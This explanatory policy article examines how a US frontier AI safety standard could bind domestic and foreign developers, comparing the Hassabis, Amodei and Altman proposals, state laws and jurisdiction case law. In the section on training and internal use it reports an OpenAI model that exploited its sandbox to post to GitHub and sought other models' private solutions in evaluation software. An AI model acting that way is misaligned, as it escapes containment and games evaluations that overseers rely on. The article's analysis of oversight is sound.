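# Can a national AI safety standard work when foreign developers are not bound by it?

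## The proposals for a US standard and whom each would cover

A national AI safety standard is one country's set of requirements for the most capable AI models, covering tests for dangerous abilities before release, security around the trained model, and prompt reports when something goes wrong. In December 2026 the United States still had no such standard in federal law. The heads of three leading American developers had each published a plan for one, all within about five weeks, that would place their own products under outside control: Dario Amodei of Anthropic in June, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in July.

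US authorities can enforce a standard against a company in California without much difficulty, but some of the strongest competitors work in China and elsewhere, where American inspectors have no right of entry. How much that matters depends first on what each proposal would require and which developers it would cover.

### Standards, duties and the enforcement gap

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer, or lab, is a company or institute that trains one. Because the frontier moves, a rule has to define it by something measurable. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would use scores on a set of benchmarks (common tests of ability) that an expert body keeps up to date. Anthropic (2026), in the policy framework that accompanied Amodei's essay, would set a threshold of 10²⁵ for training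 compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

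The choice of threshold matters a good deal for foreign developers. A benchmark would cover a capable model however little it cost to train, while a compute threshold would miss a developer who achieved the same capability with less computing. Anthropic accepts that this may happen over time and suggests a threshold based on capabilities for that case. A lab that gives its models away may earn too little to meet the revenue test, so only its research spending could bring it under the rules.

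A technical standard is a written specification of how to run a test, what to record and what counts as a pass. A company that ignores one breaks no law, so the duty to comply has to come from somewhere else, usually a statute, licence or contract that makes compliance a condition of something the company wants. In June 2026, AI executives offered the leaders of the G7, the group of large democratic economies, a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the offer, provided that they and civil society help write the standards and that somebody can enforce them. A standards regime therefore needs requirements, a body that tests whether developers meet them, and a penalty for those who fail.

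The enforcement gap is the frontier development or use that a standard aims to make safer but that its enforcers cannot inspect or cannot penalise. For example, an American body could test a downloaded foreign model thoroughly and find it dangerous but have nobody to fine, or it could have the power to fine a company but no access to its unreleased models. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could contain today's cyber capabilities and graver biological and nuclear threats.

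### The three plans

Hassabis models his proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI body would also get most of its money from the industry it covers, enough to hire first-rate engineers and run tests at scale. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security matters. Independent members would hold a majority on its board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community.

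Review would be voluntary at first. Frontier labs would share a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get round safety guardrails, and signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Hassabis writes that this step could follow quickly, but he sets no date and gives no criterion for deciding when the tests are good enough. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger warranted it, and the absence of some developers would matter more for this power than for any other in the plan.

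Amodei's plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government more power. He compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could speed up the other dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block or reverse the release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

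Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a comparison of the three plans, describes Amodei's as a federal agency with the power to block a model from the first day. Anthropic's framework is looser. Developers would run their own tests and, within six months of the law's enactment, engage at least one independent evaluator to check their risk assessments. The framework lists several enforcement powers that lawmakers could give the agency, including fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, an order to restrict a model already in use. In one variant, the agency would have to sue before it could impose any of these. Anthropic adds that lawmakers could begin with a lighter option and revisit the choice later.

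Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies to deal with countries outside American jurisdiction. Members would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, and deny both to adversaries. This should steadily increase both the appeal of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but plans for the possibility that some countries won't.

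In the Financial Times, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set safety standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and open the technology to nations and companies that follow its rules. In the op-ed's Arabic translation, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (Altman, 2026), a country joins by keeping the forum's rules, and companies inside it undergo regular audits and certification to secure their access to advanced systems. It is unclear whether he means companies that build frontier models or companies that want to use them. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026), a Greek report on the op-ed, describes companies operating in member countries as seeking certification to keep their access, which would fit a bank as well as a lab. A separate sentence covers the labs, describing the forum as a governance mechanism over them and a safeguard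 against commercial pressure to race.

It is also not settled who could join. When Altman floated the idea at the G7 summit in June, an OpenAI colleague described it to reporters as a forum for democratic countries, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The op-ed treats the G7 as a starting point and does not limit membership by political system. One of its precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency, dates from the early Cold War and had both superpowers as members, which suggests that China could join, though Altman does not say so. OpenAI renewed the call for a US-led coalition in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies a weakness in the nuclear comparison,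 in that inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train frontier models.

The three men would impose obligations under different conditions. Hassabis's would apply when a model enters the US market, Amodei's when a developer passes a certain size, and Altman's when a country joins. If a US lab trained a dangerous model and used it only internally, Hassabis's proposal would not cover the model because it was never deployed. Anthropic would require the lab to cover the model in its six-monthly risk report if it were substantially riskier than what the lab sells.

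### Where things stand in December 2026

None of the three plans is law. So far there is only a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to Mondaq, it has four layers. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment; an internal team checks that these controls work; an external auditor or evaluator checks them again; and an independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It contains no penalty, puts no agency in charge and sets up no government certification. It also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the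 company will read the report. All the corporate signatories are American. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments of this type can still shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign, but that effect is slow.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a board committee carry out a first review by 31 January. Several states, including California and New York, have passed frontier AI laws. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation like the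 one Hassabis proposed had stalled by August. Several bills in Congress would impose binding duties, but none has passed. The Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November while Trump keeps the White House, which makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

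### Four kinds of developer

Foreign developers are in quite different positions relative to an American rule, so it helps to separate four kinds of developer when judging the proposals.

A home company, or its parent, has its headquarters in the United States, along with staff and assets that a court can reach. Google DeepMind is a home company because Google owns it, although Hassabis works from London. A foreign company selling in the US has its people and computers abroad but has American revenue to lose, for example from an app or from a paid connection that lets other firms' software call its model.

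Some foreign developers publish open weights, the trained parameters of a model, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. Americans may use these models heavily without signing a contract with the developer. The last group is foreign companies and governments that serve only their own countries and release nothing that Americans can copy. Their models could still cause harm across borders, for instance in a cyberattack.

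One organisation can occupy more than one of these positions. For example, a lab may sell access to its best model in the United States, publish the weights of an older one, and build a third for its own government. The table shows what each plan is meant to cover, without assessing whether it would do so in practice.

| Developer | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home company | Yes, by invitation first, later as a condition of US deployment | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, if the US joins and keeps the forum's rules |
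| Foreign company selling in the US | Yes, on the same terms | Yes by the wording, which has no nationality test | Only if its country joins |
| Foreign developer publishing open weights | Yes, if the model is frontier-class | No separate rule; the same thresholds apply | Only if its country joins; open weights go unmentioned |
| Foreign company or government serving only its own country | No, short of a later international agreement | Not by the testing rules; coalition and chip controls instead | Only if its country joins |

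Hassabis makes the broadest claim, that his rules could cover every frontier model, wherever its developer is based and whether or not its weights are public. He does not commit to covering them all, and the only sanction he names is exclusion from the US market. Anthropic's framework would also cover foreign sellers, though it is less explicit about this. Anthropic defines a covered developer by compute and money alone and wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It would scale fines with global annual revenue, so a company with small American sales could still face a large fine. However, Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and does not explain how an agency would collect from a company with nothing in the country. Altman's forum could in principle cover every country, but it would have no power over one that declines to join.

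People tend to draw one of two conclusions from this table. Some expect a large market's rule to spread abroad, because American customers are worth a great deal, a company that must pass an American test has little reason to build a second, less careful model for everyone else, and governments without their own testers can use the results. Hassabis hopes for something similar. He offers the US body as a starting point for shared international standards, and he expects the "frontier" label to be prestigious enough that labs will want it. Others expect the rule to handicap the companies it binds, because a review takes weeks, a failed test can delay a product for longer, and a rival under no such duty can use that time to catch up. The Trump administration has shared that worry. Axios reports that it was determined not to choke off American innovation in the race against China.

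## How a national standard binds the labs at home

Both expectations assume that an American rule would bind American labs. It generally would, because a government has several ways to make a company inside its borders comply. How strong they are depends on when a lab's duties begin and what the lab loses by ignoring them.

### What a government can reach

An American company exists under the law of the state that incorporated it. A court can order it to produce documents, pay a fine or stop a particular activity, and if it refuses, the court can seize money from its accounts. Its executives and engineers live where a subpoena can reach them. Data centres are large and connected to the grid, so inspectors can find them and, with a warrant, enter them. A court can also order the operator to switch machines off. Government agencies that buy AI services can refuse to buy from a lab that ignores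 the standard.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to file a statement that officials can use to identify whom to question and whom to sue. Under the final text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement must list the developer's main address, each of its offices in the state and three people who will answer official questions. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

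Employees also matter because much of what a regulator wants to know is visible only from inside the company. California's frontier AI law bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that New York's legislators removed a similar protection from the RAISE Act before it became final.

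Voluntary agreements give the government weaker access to models than a law would. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have agreements to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that labs currently decide whether to give outside evaluators access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A lab that expected a bad result could withhold its next model from testing.

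### Training, internal use and release

A rule can apply when a lab starts training a model, starts using it internally, or releases it. At the start of training, a government can ask for notice, security around the weights, and a plan for what the lab will do if dangerous abilities appear, but there is no model to test yet. Once training ends, the lab may use the model internally for weeks or months to write code and run experiments before any customer sees it. Release is the easiest point to regulate, since the model is complete and the lab has a commercial reason to cooperate.

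A rule that applies only at release does not cover what can go wrong earlier. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) describes a powerful OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions during internal testing about where to post the result of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a computing environment with no access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result on GitHub. In another case, it looked for a way into the evaluation software to see other models' private solutions. OpenAI paused deployment and developed new safeguards, but a release rule would not have required it to do anything, because no customer had the model.

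The state laws in California, New York and Illinois go a little further than this. All three define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company can become one before the model is finished. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they manage the risks of internal use. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer has to report on an individual model only when it makes that model available to a third party, and sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. None of the laws requires a developer to get permission to train or release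 a model.

The three laws also leave a gap in incident reporting, because theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model, these laws would not require the lab to tell anyone until somebody was hurt. This was partly deliberate, at least in California, where a State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to SB 53 that narrowed some incident categories to those that cause actual harm. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls is reportable without an injury, but only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

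### Three state laws and their fines

The three laws impose mostly the same duties. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including that of its affiliates, must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must report on each new model and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The laws differ mainly in timing, auditing and fines.

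| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
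| Failure to file a disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

In each state, the attorney general can sue a company for failing to follow its own framework, so the company largely writes the standard that binds it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. California still needs to build up its capacity to check them.

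Illinois has gone furthest on outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all the material it reasonably needs and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea amid what CSIS describes as industry opposition.

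The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer has to earn more than $500 million a year to count as large, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones until a 2026 amendment cut both by 90%. California's bill also started with a $10 million maximum, which was cut to $1 million. The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) shows the same for Illinois. A frontier developer with lower revenue therefore has to report incidents but faces no such fine if it doesn't.

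New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The rule resembles a licensing requirement, but the specific penalty for not filing comes to $365,000 over a year. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a spokeswoman gave no details of how it would act against companies that fail to register. A domestic lab would probably worry less about the fine than about a lawsuit by the attorney general and the documents and publicity that come with it.

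These laws also allow for a national standard. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois would defer to a federal rule only if it also matched the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. If Congress passed something weaker, labs would still need the independent audits Illinois requires, unless Congress also overrode state law.

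### Where FINRA gets its power

Hassabis's model, FINRA, has a stronger sanction than any of these fines, because it can put a firm out of business. That power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and, with few exceptions, join a registered securities association. FINRA is the only one, so almost any firm that wants to deal in securities with the public has to be a member. Members agree to follow FINRA's rules and open their books to its examiners. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and an expelled firm loses the membership that the law requires.

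The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rule changes, and a firm that FINRA has disciplined can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that kind of power unsupervised.

Without such a law, an AI body would have only the members who chose to join, and they could leave after a bad test. To give it FINRA's powers, Congress would have to define a frontier developer and make it illegal for one to train or deploy a frontier model in the United States without being a member. Congress would also have to choose an agency to approve the body's rules and hear appeals. Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering the SEC for this role. Kahn notes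 that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But that authority was written for securities, and an AI body would probably need a new statute. An executive order could help set up the body, but could not by itself make membership compulsory.

Congress would also have to decide what the body may inspect. Nguyen and colleagues want it to have access to internal systems that a lab has not deployed. They would tie that access to the lab's multi-year funding commitment so that the lab could not quietly withdraw either one. They also want rules for handling secret findings set before there are any, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack is itself dangerous. If the body is to coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests, Congress would need to protect it from antitrust law,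 which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

Expulsion would also work differently for AI. An expelled broker can no longer trade for customers, which is most of what a broker does, while a lab would still have its model after expulsion and could keep using it internally unless the law forbade that too.

Critics have long complained that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted", but in the first year it had this power it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which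 advises securities litigators, counted at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label based on public records.

FINRA does have outside checks, since its board must have more public members than industry members and the SEC oversees it. An unused label is also weak evidence by itself, because firms may clean up to avoid it, although SLCG's 13 make that harder to believe. Supporters of an industry body for AI, such as the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, argue that it would be better than direct government regulation. These points don't resolve Bennett's objection, since a board with a public majority can still set fines too low. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the public members' conflicts of interest can shift over time and draw the board away from public priorities. They would let industry money pay for shared testing tools but not for whoever writes the safety criteria.

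FINRA can also usually compare a broker's records with a written rule, but there is no settled science of testing frontier models. An AI body that expelled a lab over a disputed test would therefore have a much harder time defending its decision on appeal than FINRA would.

### Public promises and emergency orders

Until Congress acts, the federal government has two other ways to bind a US lab. One is to hold it to its own promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and the Cato Institute argues that this could make the voluntary White House accord partly enforceable. If a lab publicly claimed that an outside auditor was checking its controls when it had no auditor, the FTC could allege deception. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them.

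A first case of this kind usually ends in an order without a large fine, and the heavier penalties come if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating that order. This kind of enforcement is slow, and it depends on the promise being specific. The accord commits labs to "robust" internal controls, and Cato asks who would decide whether a lab's controls are robust and whether a clean audit would protect it from a lawsuit. Enforcement also doesn't reach labs that never signed the accord, because they made no promise. State law is more direct because SB 53 already prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they misled a customer.

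The other way to bind the labs is an emergency order. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible jailbreak, a way round the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. By 1 July the department had reversed the ban on Fable 5.

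Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the administration extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They do not give the legal basis, exact scope or duration, so the case shows little beyond the government's willingness to act against a second lab. In his June essay, Amodei had endorsed a power to block unsafe releases, and Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the Anthropic order as a use of that power. The order was legally narrower. It rested on export control, concerned models already in use and formally restricted only foreigners, although for Anthropic's customers it amounted to a recall.

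The episode shows that the government can stop an American lab's product almost overnight without a safety statute. But other labs can't learn from such an order what they must do to avoid one. Cato worries that the administration could also use export controls as a sanction under the accord, with few limits on when and why. A standard with published tests and a right of appeal would at least let labs know what is required of them.

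### Would the labs leave?

Opponents of strict rules often warn that labs will move somewhere more relaxed. What a lab would gain depends on what it moves.

Suppose an American company trains its next model in a data centre abroad. California's SB 53 defines a developer by what it trains and does not limit where the training happens. New York's RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, so it covers a model trained overseas once New Yorkers can use it. Both states would still require the company's framework, model reports and incident reports, and the company would still have American accounts from which to pay a fine. If it used the model only abroad, RAISE would probably not apply unless staff in New York had helped to develop it. SB 53 would still apply as written, though the company might challenge California's power to regulate conduct elsewhere.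 Congress could avoid that dispute by writing a rule that covers American companies wherever they train.

However, American officials could not enter the building to inspect it, or have its power cut, without the host government's help. Illinois's audit rule partly gets around this by requiring the company to give its auditor the necessary access, wherever the records are.

Google DeepMind would be subject to the state laws even when working from London. The $500 million test includes affiliates' revenue, so Google's income makes DeepMind a large developer however little DeepMind earns itself. The framework and reporting requirements would apply, as would the fines, and Google has plenty of assets in California to pay them. It would be harder to question a researcher in London or search the office there, and it is doubtful that California's whistleblower protection would help someone employed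 in Britain. An order like the one in June could hit DeepMind particularly hard, because it would lock out any London engineer who isn't American. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American labs are foreign-born and conclude that such a ban shuts out most of the labs' engineers. They probably overstate the effect, because many of those people will have become citizens, but the problem would be serious for any lab.

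A company could also leave the United States, but the state laws would still apply to it as long as it kept its American users. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of the headquarters does not by itself decide who is covered, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. That coverage doesn't settle how well a state could enforce the laws against a company with nothing left in the country. To escape the duties entirely, the company would have to give up its American customers, which makes no sense as a way to avoid a $1 million fine. A federal power to block releases would be a stronger reason to leave, but moving wouldn't stop the government from blocking the lab's model in the American market.

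The dropped audit clauses in California and New York suggest that labs have had less drastic ways to lighten their obligations than leaving the country. The more realistic risk is that they stay American but move some training and internal use abroad. A standard that applied only at release would give them no reason to do so, but it would also miss the dangers that arise before release. Covering training and internal use would require either auditors with the right to inspect the work overseas or an agreement with the host country.

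## How US law reaches foreign developers that sell in the United States

A Chinese lab can sell to Americans over the internet without an office, staff or bank account in the United States. Congress can write a rule that covers such a lab, and an American court can probably hear a case against it, but neither step makes the lab comply. Lawyers therefore distinguish the power to make rules for someone, the power to bring them before a court, and the power to make them obey. A government usually has all three over a home lab. The first two also extend far beyond its borders, but it can mostly use the third only within them.

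### Making a rule for a foreign company

Congress can regulate conduct abroad, but American courts assume that a statute does not do so unless it gives a clear sign that it does, partly to avoid clashes with other countries' laws. This is called the presumption against extraterritoriality. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New (Old) Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* points out that the reach of US law changes whenever the presumption does, and that the presumption has changed a lot lately.

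In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued in New York because part of the alleged fraud took place in Florida. Lower courts had long allowed such cases if enough of the conduct or its effects occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that test and limited the securities-fraud rule to shares listed on American exchanges or otherwise traded in the United States. Within a month, Congress passed a provision meant to let the government, but not private investors, pursue foreign frauds that have foreseeable and substantial effects in the country. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court found a clear sign that Congress meant the federal racketeering law to reach some conduct abroad, since at least one of the crimes it lists can happen only there. But the Court still required private plaintiffs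 to show an injury inside the United States.

*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) is more useful for AI. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, won about $96 million from a former distributor that had put Hetronic's trademarks on its own products and sold them mostly in Europe. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. The majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, applied a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress clearly applied a provision to foreign conduct. If it did not, the provision applies only if the conduct it regulates took place in the United States. Four justices would have asked instead whether the harm, customer confusion, arose there.

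If Congress made it illegal to train a frontier model without having it tested, and did not mention location, the law would not cover a lab that trained one in Hangzhou, even if the model later harmed Americans. If Congress instead made it illegal to offer an untested model to users in the United States, the law would cover the lab's offer to those users, because the offer happens in the United States even if the servers and engineers are in China. A developer might still argue that it "deploys" its model where the computers run, so the statute should define deployment by the user's location.

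Congress could also explicitly cover training abroad, and it could cite the effects doctrine in support. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed American antitrust claims against London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict the insurance available in the United States. The law applied because the reinsurers allegedly intended their agreement to have a substantial effect in the country, and it did. They argued that British law permitted their conduct, but the Court found no true conflict because British law did not require that conduct and they could have obeyed the laws of both countries.

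This argument is weaker for rules on training. A conspiracy among insurers affects American customers as soon as it works, while a training run doesn't affect Americans until someone uses or steals the model. Here there could also be a true conflict of laws. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and Beijing could treat a demand for model weights or training records the same way. A rule on US deployment avoids most of this problem, since a lab that cannot obey both governments can stay out of the American market.

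### Bringing it before a court

A court also needs power over the defendant, called personal jurisdiction. In state courts the Fourteenth Amendment requires "minimum contacts", which usually means that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the claim is connected to that business. Federal courts generally apply the same limits. A lab that sells subscriptions to Californians would probably meet this test in California. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company over data it had collected from his phone, although the company had not singled out California.

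Congress can go further, and the main authority for this is the Supreme Court's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). The case arose from two lawsuits that American victims and their families brought over attacks in Israel and the West Bank. One group won $655.5 million in 2015, but an appeals court threw out the award because the attacks had not been aimed at the United States. Congress then passed a law in 2019 that treats the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority as having consented to such lawsuits if they pay attackers or attackers' families, or carry on certain activities on US soil.

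The Court upheld that law. It reasoned that the minimum contacts requirement exists largely to keep each state from intruding on the others, a limit that does not apply to the federal government in foreign affairs. The Fifth Amendment therefore allows a more flexible test when a federal statute authorises jurisdiction.

The Court did not say how flexible. It stressed that the 2019 law named two organisations with long-standing ties to the United States, covered one type of claim and did not bring any "run-of-the-mill private defendant" into court. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), calls the holding modest. The law-firm article *A New Reach for RICO and Antitrust Plaintiffs* argues that the reasoning extends to other federal statutes that allow nationwide service of court papers, including antitrust law. However, Transnational Litigation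 Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington has since affirmed the dismissal of racketeering claims against three companies in a dispute between foreign parties over events abroad.

*Fuld* makes little difference to a lab with many paying American customers, because those sales would usually satisfy the older test too. It matters more for a developer that has few American sales or only publishes its weights. Congress could provide that any company offering a frontier model to American users accepts federal jurisdiction in cases about the safety rule. Unlike the 2019 law, this would cover ordinary companies, but it would have a good chance of being upheld because it would rest on something they do in the United States. Congress should also require these companies to appoint a US agent to receive court papers, because China requires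 foreign court papers to pass through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months.

### Making it comply

If the lab ignores the lawsuit, the court can rule against it by default and impose a fine. Collecting it is much harder, because courts rarely enforce another country's fines, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to do so for an American regulator. European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. Between 2022 and 2024, privacy authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

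Fines work better when the foreign company has an American business to protect, because a lab without one could decline to pay. In August 2026, TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, agreed to pay $400 million to settle a children's privacy case with the Justice Department (Viviani, 2026, *TikTok, ByteDance reach $400 million settlement with US Justice Dept*).

The practical penalty for a foreign developer is losing its American customers. It reaches most of them through app stores, cloud hosts and payment firms, many of which are American. The US government can use the threat of fines to make those American companies cut the developer off.

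Congress used this method against TikTok. The 2024 law described in the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) made it illegal for anyone to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States while it remained under Chinese control. The maximum fine was $5,000 for each American user who got the app through a company's services. TikTok had 170 million American users, so an app store could in theory have owed $850 billion. ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling the app in a "qualified divestiture". The president had to find that the sale would end both Chinese control and any working relationship with ByteDance, including over the recommendation algorithm. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

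The Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. It assumed that free-speech protections applied, but accepted that the government wanted to keep Americans' data from China and was not trying to suppress particular views. The justices emphasised that their decision was narrow, so a law about AI models would need its own analysis. They also noted that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who use a foreign model do have them, so a test for cyberattack capabilities would be easier to defend than one that failed a model for its political answers.

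The government then chose not to enforce the law. TikTok shut down in the United States but quickly came back, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts. President Trump told the Justice Department not to penalise the companies that carried it. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit count five extensions, of 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days, according to Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority*.

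The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together hold 45% of the new American company, which licenses its algorithm from ByteDance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* reports that the new company will retrain the algorithm on American users' data and that Oracle will check the source code. Lawmakers from both parties asked whether the algorithm was free of Chinese influence, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*. In March two investors in rival companies sued the Trump administration, arguing that the licence is the kind of cooperation the law forbids (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing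 it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026).

The threat of a ban changed who owns TikTok's American business, but the change took a year longer than Congress had planned, and ByteDance still supplies the technology that worried lawmakers. The president decided whether to enforce the ban and whether the sale was good enough. An AI law drafted the same way would be open to the same kind of bargaining, especially if millions of Americans liked a model it restricted.

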